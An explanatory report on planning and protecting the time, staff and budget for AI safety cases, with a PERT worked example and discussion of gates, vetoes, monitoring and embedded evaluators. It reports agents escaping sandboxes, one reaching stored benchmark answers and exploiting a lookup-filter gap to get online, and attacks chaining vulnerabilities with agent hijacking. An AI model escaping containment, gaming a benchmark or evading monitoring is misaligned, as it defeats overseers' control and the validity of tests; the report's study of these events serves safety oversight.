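With good tests, the producers of an AI safety case could gather some kinds of evidence in days that would take a nuclear engineer years. A developer can copy a model, run thousands of trials at once, examine its internal activity and retrain it from an earlier checkpoint, whereas engineers cannot repeatedly melt down a reactor to measure how often its emergency cooling works. Behaviour that emerges only over weeks of use would still take weeks to observe.

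The nuclear assessment's five years is how long two designs took to satisfy the regulators, whereas the four months and six weeks for Apollo's pilot and Transluce's are limits agreed in advance. The assessors in those pilots may therefore reach the end without an answer. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, have warned that this could happen to Apollo because of its limited access, according to EconoTimes.

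### Whether more spending produces a better case

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources, lack access or carry little weight in decisions. This is an opinion, and Apollo sells its expertise in such evaluations, so it stands to gain if they are well funded. Apollo also doesn't say what level of resources would be enough.

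In July 2025, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They found two new security vulnerabilities and at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections about half the time, OpenAI reports. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, the producer of a safety case could have cited its work as evidence that the product was secure.

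Extra analysis reversed the finding in this case, but the example doesn't show how often that happens. OpenAI chose it for a post about successful collaboration, and probably would not have included a further month of analysis that changed nothing. CAISI's team also combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, which may have mattered more than the extra time.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the three investigators had too much material for the time available and used AI agents to get through it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More days on site would have let people check more of that output. But extra time wouldn't have given them a good way to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, which Greenblatt said didn't exist yet.

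Small reviews can still be worthwhile. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring with about six person-weeks of work. The first few weeks of any outside review may be especially productive, because newcomers notice faults that the staff have stopped seeing. This system may also have had many faults to find. Without a second review of the same version, there is no way to tell whether another six person-weeks would have found as many more.

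Access may limit an assessment more than money does. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor who doesn't know a dataset exists won't ask for it, no matter how long the contract is. A producer inside the company has the same problem if colleagues are too busy to answer questions.

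A good test would give teams with similar skills different amounts of time on the same system, then compare the faults they found and the conclusions they reached. None of the projects above did this. Transluce's work may come closest. According to thezvi, Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow Transluce's six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If the longer assessment overturned findings from the pilot, that would be evidence that the pilot was too small. But Transluce also expects broader access and more models the second time, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the extra two weeks.

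## Setting a budget and a schedule: a worked example

Figures from other projects transfer poorly, so a developer has to estimate its own safety case task by task. Project managers have used a method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) for such estimates since the late 1950s. Applied to a safety case, the planning has six steps:

1. List the tasks and note what each one has to wait for.
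2. Estimate the length of each task three ways: optimistic, likely and pessimistic.
3. Find the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another.
4. Add up the staff, computing power and outside review.
5. Add a reserve of time, based on how sure the decision-maker wants to be of the date.
6. Count back from the decision to find the start date.

### Three estimates for each task

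This section's invented example covers one safety case for one decision, whether to release a model. Its durations and staff numbers don't come from any developer, and a real team would replace them with its own.

PERT turns the three estimates for a task into a mean and a standard deviation:

mean = (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

standard deviation = (pessimistic − optimistic) ÷ 6

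The likely value counts four times as much as either extreme. The standard deviation measures how far the real duration tends to fall from the mean. Dividing by six assumes the extremes lie about three standard deviations either side of the middle, a range that covers nearly every outcome.

The team thinks building the evaluations will probably take four weeks. It might take as few as three weeks, or as many as 11 if validation shows that the tests don't measure the right ability and the team has to start again. The mean is (3 + 4 × 4 + 11) ÷ 6 = 5 weeks, and the standard deviation is (11 − 3) ÷ 6 = 1.33 weeks.

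| Task | Optimistic / likely / pessimistic (weeks) | Mean | Standard deviation | People | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat models | 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 |
| Building evaluations | 3 / 4 / 11 | 5 | 1.33 | 6 | 30 |
| Running evaluations | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 | 12 |
| Safeguard tests | 2 / 4 / 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 5 | 20 |
| Argument and confidence assessment | 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 6 |
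| Independent review | 2 / 3 / 10 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 | 16 |
| Rework | 1 / 2 / 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 8 |
| Total effort | | | | | 98 |

The pessimistic estimate of ten weeks for the review is plausible, because METR took about three months to publish its review of one section of an Anthropic report.

### The critical path and the reserve

The team can run the evaluations and test the safeguards at the same time. Both tasks need finished evaluations and a near-final model, meaning a version close enough to release that the results will still apply. Every other task waits for the one before it. This gives two possible paths from start to finish, and the path through the safeguard tests is longer:

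2 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 19 weeks

The path through the evaluation runs takes 18 weeks, so those runs can finish about a week late without delaying the decision. Schedulers call this allowance float.

The planner finds the standard deviation of the whole path by squaring the standard deviations of its six tasks, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. The squares add up to 4.33, so the path's standard deviation is about 2.1 weeks.

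If a manager asks each team for its most likely duration and adds up the answers along the critical path, the total is 17 weeks. This is two weeks less than the mean because the most likely durations don't account for possible long delays in the evaluations and the review. The project has about a 17 per cent chance of finishing within 17 weeks, assuming its duration follows a normal distribution.

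A 19-week schedule has an even chance. For 90 per cent confidence, the planner adds 1.28 standard deviations to the mean:

19 + 1.28 × 2.08 = 21.7 weeks

That rounds up to 22 weeks, including a three-week reserve. If four people work through the reserve, it adds 12 person-weeks. The developer also needs someone to answer the reviewers' questions for four weeks, which the table leaves out. The full budget is then 98 + 12 + 4 = 114 person-weeks.

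If the decision is due on Monday 28 June 2027, the team has to start on 25 January. It needs the near-final model by 15 March, when the evaluations should be ready. If the model arrives two weeks late, the delay uses up two of the three reserve weeks before anyone has tested it.

### Why the date may still be too early

The calculation depends on assumptions that tend to make a schedule look safer than it is. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* distinguishes three possible sources of error in the figures for a single task: the assumed shape of the distribution, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and imprecise estimates.

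The shape of the distribution matters least in this example. The evaluations and the review are more likely to run very late than very early, so the total isn't quite normally distributed, but allowing for this moves the 90 per cent date by only about a tenth of a week.

The assumption that delays in different tasks are independent matters more. A shortage of computing power or the loss of an experienced engineer could slow several tasks at once. In the extreme case, where all six tasks run early or late together, the standard deviations add directly to 4.3 weeks, and the 90 per cent date becomes 24.6 weeks.

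The greatest danger is that the estimates are wrong. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) compared the original estimates with the actual durations for nine related projects, adding up each project's tasks as if they had been done one after another. If managers had used PERT to set dates with 90 per cent confidence, eight of the nine projects would have finished late, mainly because the estimates were consistently optimistic. In a second group of five projects, the totals were so far above or below the forecasts that PERT's assumption that task durations are independent was not credible.

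Trietsch and Baker also compared the spread of task durations, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, across several kinds of project. The lowest value they found was about 0.37, and the median was about 1. The highest in the invented example is 0.33, for the review. If the example's tasks kept their means but had the median spread, the 90 per cent date would be about 30 weeks. The data include construction work but no AI safety cases, so this figure is more a warning about narrow estimates than a forecast.

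Trietsch and Baker recommend calibrating estimates against the organisation's own past projects. If a developer's earlier safety cases took 30 per cent longer than planned, it should multiply the whole schedule by 1.3, which moves the 90 per cent date from 22 weeks to about 28. They applied a fuller version of this method to the nine projects and found that eight would have met their dates. But they were testing their own proposal and used the other projects in each group as the historical record, so a planner working in advance might do less well.

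This works only if the records are accurate. In one construction project, suspiciously many tasks had finished exactly on schedule. Trietsch and Baker attribute this to people who finish early but report that they finished on time. A team should record when it actually finished the work, even if the result then went unused for a week.

A first safety case has no such record, so 22 weeks is probably too short a commitment. It would be wiser to give the decision-maker a range of 22 to 30 weeks and narrow it as the tasks finish.

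### Parallel tasks

Tasks that run side by side create another delay, which schedulers call merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, illustrates this in *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* with two tests that must both finish before a project can continue. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 per cent. With a third such test, the chance falls to 22 per cent.

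Merge bias adds only about 0.03 weeks of expected delay to the invented schedule, because the evaluation runs usually finish a week before the safeguard tests and so rarely hold up the argument. If the evaluation runs had the same mean and spread as the safeguard tests, the expected delay would be nearly 0.4 weeks.

A real safety case has many more parallel tasks. Suppose it covers five kinds of harm, with a separate team for each, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of delivering its results on time. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five deliver on time is only 59 per cent. A manager who hears five confident progress reports could easily miss this.

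The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* accepts PERT as a good approximation for a single path but advises against it for schedules with parallel paths, which nearly all real projects have. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project where PERT left the manager "grossly misled" about the chance of finishing on time. The bias is worst when several paths have similar lengths and large uncertainties, as might happen when separate teams test for different harms.

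The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random duration for every task, uses the later finishing time wherever paths meet, and records the project's finishing date. After thousands of repetitions, the planner can find the date by which 90 per cent of the simulated projects had finished. The planner can also make several tasks slow down together, so that the simulation no longer assumes their durations are independent. The result still depends on the estimates people supply.

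GAO gives an example of a project that went without one, the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter, a large patrol ship. In early 2011 its schedule had 3,920 activities left, and managers had identified a single risk. The milestone that worried the shipbuilder most was already five days behind, and 57 activities fed into it. A simulation could have shown how much reserve it needed.

### The launch window

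Only the first seven of the 19 weeks of work can be done before the near-final model exists. The safeguard tests, argument, review and rework take the other 12. A developer that allows three weeks between the near-final model and the launch decision can't finish this safety case in time, because those four tasks would take six weeks even at their optimistic durations.

Even if the team finished building the evaluations months ahead, it would still have 12 weeks of work to do when the model arrived. The team can shorten those 12 weeks by giving reviewers the scope, threat models and test designs while engineers are still building the evaluations. If that cut the final review from four weeks to two, 10 weeks would remain.

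In the example, adding staff or overtime would save little time in the launch window, though GAO notes that managers tend to respond to delays this way. Nine people spend 32 person-weeks on evaluation runs and safeguard tests, so even a perfect division of the work among them would save less than half a week. Extra people at the developer would not speed up the review.

The same schedule limits how many models the developer can release. One team that completes each safety case before starting the next can't finish three in a year, because they would take 57 weeks, or 66 with a three-week reserve for each.

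The team could start each safety case when the previous one goes to review. It would then begin a new case every 13 weeks and finish three in about 45. It would need ten people during the two weeks when four are reworking one case and six are building evaluations for the next. The near-final models would also have to arrive at the right times. If a reviewer found a serious fault, the team would have to choose which case to delay.

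These totals count only release decisions. A developer that also reviews training and internal use, as OpenAI does, needs time for those decisions too. Much of the evidence can be used for more than one decision, but someone has to check that it fits each one.

### A standing team or one formed for each launch

The invented safety case needs only three people during the first two weeks, but nine while the evaluations and safeguard tests run at the same time. A team formed for each launch fits these changes better than a permanent team and leaves specialists free for other work between launches, but its members have to learn the earlier evidence every time. If six of them each need two weeks to do so, the developer uses 12 person-weeks before they contribute anything.

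A standing team of nine supplies 396 person-weeks a year if each person works 44 weeks after leave. Three safety cases take 246 of those, not counting the 16 person-weeks of outside review in each. The remaining 150 would have to cover the reserves, questions from reviewers, upkeep of cases already in use, and repairs to worn-out evaluations. If the developer instead hires for the average load of under six people, it will be short of staff in the busiest weeks of every case.

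A reasonable compromise is to keep four permanent staff, enough to write the argument and handle rework, and bring in named specialists for the evaluations and safeguard tests. The permanent staff keep the records and know why earlier teams trusted or rejected a test. This works only if the specialists' managers have agreed to release them for those weeks.

Contractors can supply some of the additional people. They are most useful for building evaluations, the largest task in the table at 30 person-weeks, particularly if the developer lacks specialists in the relevant field. Hiring them to write the argument saves little, because that task takes only six person-weeks including the confidence assessment, and an outside writer would spend part of that time asking staff what the results mean. The Nimrod safety case, which a contractor largely wrote, also shows the risk of relying on outsiders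 to understand the system.

Outside reviewers need a separate line in the budget, and the developer should book them before the work starts. Their optimistic estimate of two weeks assumes that they are free when the draft arrives.

GAO won't treat a cost estimate as credible unless it includes the effects of a late finish. In this example, that means pricing extra weeks of staff time, any extension of the reviewers' contracts, and the computing power needed to repeat tests.

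### Reusing earlier cases

A second safety case should take less time and effort than the first. Suppose the team can reuse most of its threat models and evaluations, so that setting the scope takes one week instead of two and preparing the evaluations takes two weeks instead of five. The schedule then falls from 19 weeks to 15, and the effort from 98 person-weeks to 77.

All four weeks saved come from the period before the near-final model exists. The 12 weeks afterwards stay the same, so this kind of reuse lets a developer start later but doesn't help if the launch window is short. To shorten those 12 weeks, the developer has to reuse evidence about the old model, after first showing that it applies to the new one.

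Comparing the new model's scores with its predecessor's may be enough to address dangerous capabilities if the new model is no more capable and has the same safeguards and users. Evidence about alignment goes out of date sooner than evidence about dangerous capabilities.

The team can make reuse safer by marking each claim in the first safety case as being about the company or about the model. A description of how staff shut down a service may remain valid for several releases, but the result of a red-team attack on one checkpoint doesn't. For the second safety case, the team gathers new evidence for every claim about the model unless it can explain in writing why the old result still holds. The reviewers can then concentrate on the changes.

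Templates save less time than reused evidence does. They provide a structure of claims and show what has to go under each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* is a recent attempt to make the process more systematic, and draws on earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases, which a team updates as the system changes. In the example, a template that halved the time for the argument would save one calendar week and three person-weeks of work. But the producer could lose more time than the template saves by filling in every box without asking whether the structure suits the model.

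### Help from AI systems

Researchers have tried using language models to write and check assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation (2026)* uses AI agents that look up documents to draft a case for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. *LLMs as Judges (2025)* covers automatic review of cases that use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram claims and evidence. It builds on earlier studies that used language models to fill in templates and propose defeaters.

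The legal example is easier in one respect than a safety case for a frontier AI model. A law lists its requirements in writing, and much of the drafter's work is matching documents to them. There is no such list of a new model's dangers, so a system that is good at matching can produce a tidy draft that omits a hazard.

Faster drafting also saves little time in the example. Even if an AI system cut the time for the argument and confidence assessment to zero, the schedule would still be 17 weeks. The drafts need checking, and if they are longer than a person would have written, the review may take more time than the drafting saved. A developer could measure this by recording producers' and reviewers' hours, and the errors that remain, with and without AI help.

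The team would save more, 2.5 weeks and 15 person-weeks, if AI tools halved the time needed to build evaluations. Like the savings from reused evaluations, these would come before the near-final model is available.

Safeguard tests look more promising, because they fall inside the launch window. OpenAI runs teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Automated attackers can run overnight and repeat every attack after a repair. If they cut the safeguard tests from four weeks to three, the example schedule would shorten by a little less than a week, because the evaluation runs also take three weeks and would often finish last.

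These uses need different amounts of human checking. When an automated attacker breaks out of a sandbox, engineers can confirm the breach by reproducing it. A report of no findings needs more scrutiny, whether it comes from an automated attacker or a human red team, and so does an AI review that finds no defeaters. The team should therefore test its AI tools on sandboxes and arguments with known faults before it relies on a lack of findings, and should schedule time for these tests.

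The developer should also avoid using one model for every role. If the same model repairs the evaluations, writes the argument and reviews it, a single blind spot can affect all three. Anthropic had already worried about Claude debugging its own tests. In the example's budget, the safest choice would be to count savings from AI only after the tools have helped with one complete case, and to keep the four human reviewers.

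### Paying for the safeguards

A developer whose safety case relies on monitoring must pay for that monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing done to run a model rather than to update its weights, so the percentage doesn't apply to the company's total computing budget. OpenAI also said the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

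The system's design explains part of this variation. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. A workload that triggers many alerts will therefore probably cost more to monitor than one of the same size that triggers few.

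Suppose the tests in the invented budget use 100,000 hours of inference on AI chips. Monitoring them at OpenAI's rate takes another 20,000. If employees then use the approved model for 500,000 chip-hours a month, monitoring takes 100,000 chip-hours a month, and within a week it has used more than it did during all the tests. A safety case that is cheap to produce can therefore commit the developer to an expensive safeguard for as long as the model is in use. The decision-maker should see both figures, because anyone who later reduces the monitoring to save money also removes part of the argument for approval.

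A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* said the estimate reflects internal research. A developer that wants to monitor customers' use should measure the overhead on its own traffic before adopting the 20% figure.

People have to answer the alerts too. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Having staff on call at home requires fewer shifts, but those staff also have other work during the day, possibly on the next safety case.

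Stronger containment can delay the schedule and raise costs. OpenAI said its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give an amount. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and some other work remained on hold until engineers could move it to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, which is a sensible order for anyone with a safety case to finish. A planner can include such a move as a task and give it a high pessimistic estimate.

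By late October, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and to most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Even if the overhead is still 20 per cent, it now applies to more computing, so a budget based on August's coverage would be too small.

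The company has given some evidence of what this money buys. When it tested the upgraded system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the real breach. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already understood. In a real incident in September, the monitors flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. A pause of that length before the near-final model was ready would use about half of the example's three-week reserve.

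## Rules that protect the time for a safety case

A developer can budget 22 weeks for a safety case and still give its producers only ten. Often someone has promised customers or investors a launch date before anyone has estimated how long the safety work will take. Most of that work also comes last, so if the launch date doesn't move, any earlier delay leaves the producers less time.

### Why managers cut a good budget

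The cost of delay is much easier to see than the cost of a weak safety case. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a week. Three extra weeks for the safety case would cost $30 million, a figure the finance department can put in a forecast. Suppose also that cutting those weeks raises the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected loss is $50 million, so the company should wait. But nobody can measure that one percentage point with any confidence, and cutting the weeks will almost certainly not cause an accident in any one launch, so the manager who cut them will usually appear to have been right. Much of the $5 billion may also fall on people outside the company.

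Investors add to the pressure. When OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might release on different timelines just as both were preparing to go public.

Competitors may not wait either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading American developers are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that adds six weeks to a safety case could lose much of its lead. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that it paused training, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

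A safety team that has to argue for its time in the last month before a launch faces all these pressures at once. It is in a stronger position if the company agreed on the rules before it set the launch date.

### Decision gates tied to evidence

A decision gate is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body has approved the evidence. The dates in a plan with gates are forecasts, so if the safeguard tests overrun, the project changes the dates instead of cutting the tests.

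OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a gate during development as well as one before deployment. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards while still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release.

The second gate came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had set no launch date, as TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* pointed out, so the safety work had no public deadline.

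OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it has taken this precaution before, and that it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. This removes one incentive to rush, because a team that skips a difficult test can't then claim that the model is harmless, and the model gets the stricter safeguards.

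OpenAI said on 18 August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then decided one workload at a time what could resume. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it kept its largest planned run on hold while staff ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. Small runs give the producer results before the company commits to a large one, though the larger run may still produce behaviour that the small ones didn't.

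The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it had said it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. By comparison, the invented schedule above has 12 weeks of work after the near-final model arrives. OpenAI may have gathered much of its evidence before August, so the short interval doesn't prove that it approved Astra too early. Still, the delay was brief for a model at the highest capability level in OpenAI's framework.

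Work can also be stopped again after it has been approved. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark, and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark's data. It also found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, which computers use to find websites, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

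This broke an assumption in the safety case for the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and that assumption held.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before work could resume, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap, and they had to attack the system again. OpenAI set no date for either step, and the pause lasted 11 days. It also abandoned the affected run, although the run's reward signal had correctly penalised the escape. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the company planned a new run with more alignment measures.

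ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout the pause, so the company lost research time but no immediate sales. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that test results can override a launch date, because OpenAI gave up a planned October release over the model's behaviour, though it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI acknowledged on 18 November that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training were slowing its releases. It said these measures let it proceed with more confidence, according to the summary in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The admission is fairly credible, because a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate such a delay.

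Companies can get round a gate without openly breaking the rule. They might call a release a preview, let thousands of employees use a model that isn't ready for customers, or change the criteria after a model has failed them. A developer can make it harder to change the criteria by fixing them before the tests begin and recording who changes them later and why. These measures don't stop an approver from accepting a thin safety case the day before a launch.

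### Separate budgets and reporting lines

A separate budget for the safety case prevents the head of a product from taking its money or staff when the product runs late. If the safety case's producers also have a separate reporting line, someone outside the product team sets their workload and decides their promotions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a protected budget for the staff who write safety cases, so outsiders can't tell how well such a budget works at an AI developer.

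Both companies have instead moved people in response to events. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its models escaped from test environments run with outside partners. Anthropic also froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause.

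Anthropic went further in November. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These transfers probably disrupted the company's other work more than the first one did, because it needs the same people to build its next model.

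In one week, 150 engineers can do 150 person-weeks of work, more than the 114 budgeted for the whole hypothetical safety case. Few of them will write safety cases, though. Product engineers can fix a leak in a sandbox sooner than they can judge whether a biology test measures the right ability. Their work gives the producer better safeguards to cite, but someone still has to test those safeguards and write the argument.

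A transfer of staff is also easier to reverse than a budget, because managers can ask for their staff back before the next launch if the staff still belong to their old departments. Even a protected budget may not give the producers enough time if they depend on other teams for computing power or access to checkpoints, and those teams put the launch first. The leader of the Nimrod project team had his own staff but too many other duties, so a separate reporting line alone wouldn't have given him time to read the safety case.

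### The power to stop a launch

Someone has to be able to refuse approval, and it matters whether anyone can overrule them. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can therefore advise against a launch but can't stop one itself. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give individual leaders a veto over training runs rather than launches.

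A veto is most useful well before a launch. If the producer delivers the safety case only two days before the launch, the veto holder has to choose between approving a document they have hardly read and cancelling an event the whole company has prepared for. A rule that the case must arrive at least three weeks before the decision would give them a real choice. The veto holder also needs some protection from dismissal, since a chief executive who can replace the head of safety can get round a veto.

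Stopping a system that is already running takes technical means as well as authority. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. OpenAI can therefore pause a model first and investigate afterwards.

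Amodei would let regulators block an AI model's training, internal use or release if they judge the risk unacceptable. A company's leaders couldn't overrule a regulator as they can their own advisers. But the regulator would need enough experts to decide promptly, and British regulators have said they have too few.

### Minimum periods and fixed calendars

A minimum testing period prevents a company from giving evaluators a model on Thursday and launching it on Monday. Amodei has proposed a related rule for models that help to build their successors. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this purpose, and that Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Sixty days is longer than any gap between the five large Anthropic releases listed earlier.

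The rule has to specify when the testing period starts. If it starts when testers receive an early checkpoint, the developer can comply and still release a version that nobody outside has seen. If it starts before testers have working accounts and documentation, they lose part of it to administration. A stricter rule would start the period when testers have the final model and everything else they need, and restart it if the developer makes a significant change. But developers may then hesitate to fix a fault that testers find, because the fix would restart the four weeks.

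Publishing reports on a fixed calendar, as Anthropic does with its risk reports, is another way to protect time. If no launch depends on a report, nobody has a commercial reason to rush it, and its writers can follow a problem across several models. But a calendar report doesn't block a launch, so a developer can release a model the week after a report and leave readers without an updated assessment for months. The cut-off date for Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, fell nine days before the launch of Claude Opus 5. Calendar reports therefore work best as a supplement to a safety case for each major decision.

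### European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes a way to meet them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is binding and took effect in January 2026. It places more duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

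| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for evaluations | Enough for the risk and method; for most, the Code's example is at least 20 working days | No minimum |
| Evaluation staff | Technical expertise and knowledge of the field of harm | No minimum |
| Access and resources | Adequate access to the model, information, computing power and engineering support | No minimum |
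| Outside evaluators | Normally required, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how far they used them |
| Report on a new model | Due when the model goes on the market; the full version may follow up to 15 working days later if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report | Due before or at deployment |
| Regular reporting | Update at least every six months for the most capable models | Large developers summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |

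The Code is the more useful of the two for a producer who needs time. Its twenty working days are four weeks, the same as METR had with GPT-5 and a week longer than the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers that release models frequently can still meet this standard if they test several at once. But the Code gives twenty working days as an example of enough time, so a developer can argue that a familiar test needs less.

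Under the exceptions, a developer can do without outside evaluators if it shows that the new model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception spares evaluators repetitive work, but it depends on a sound comparison between the models. The 15 extra working days allow a full report to arrive three weeks after customers start using the model, too late for the report's producer to influence the decision to launch.

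California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to follow its own published safety framework. The law doesn't set a testing period, but a company that writes a four-week test into its framework is legally required to run it. Companies may therefore decide that it is safer to publish no numbers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. These conditions resemble the expiry condition of a safety case. The sections on risk assessment set no minimum time or staffing, and the company consults outside experts "as available and appropriate". A producer at OpenAI could cite the framework to demand a written justification but would find little in those sections to support a request for three more weeks.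 The framework mainly covers released models and applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company for a long time can read the test plan in January and notice in June which tests the team has dropped, which someone who visits only before launch can't do. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators continuing access to verify a company's safety practices, report incidents, and assess its models' alignment and how it trains them, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

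*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks OpenAI's first phase gives less than was pledged. He welcomes the four assessors and considers their projects valuable. But the projects are short (Apollo's team of six has four months), and the assessors get far less access than an employee. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

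The projects differ in scope. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR may choose its priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence.

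Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed object more strongly, saying the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. All three worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know how such access works in practice. They are also in dispute with OpenAI, which reportedly dismissed them over sharing information with an outside partner.

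OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that Altman had promised more than the Accord requires.

The security concern is reasonable, since every outsider with broad access is another way secrets could leak. But the restrictions also take up assessors' time. If Transluce spent one week of its six-week project arranging access, it would lose a sixth of its time. A contract could prevent this by starting the project period only once access works. It could also let assessors publish a list of the requests the company refused.

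### When competitors may not wait

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to TNW, it reasoned that the world becomes less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race ahead. That argument holds only if the rivals are more careless and would not slow down in response. It also weakens a safety team's position, because a manager can use it against almost any request for more time.

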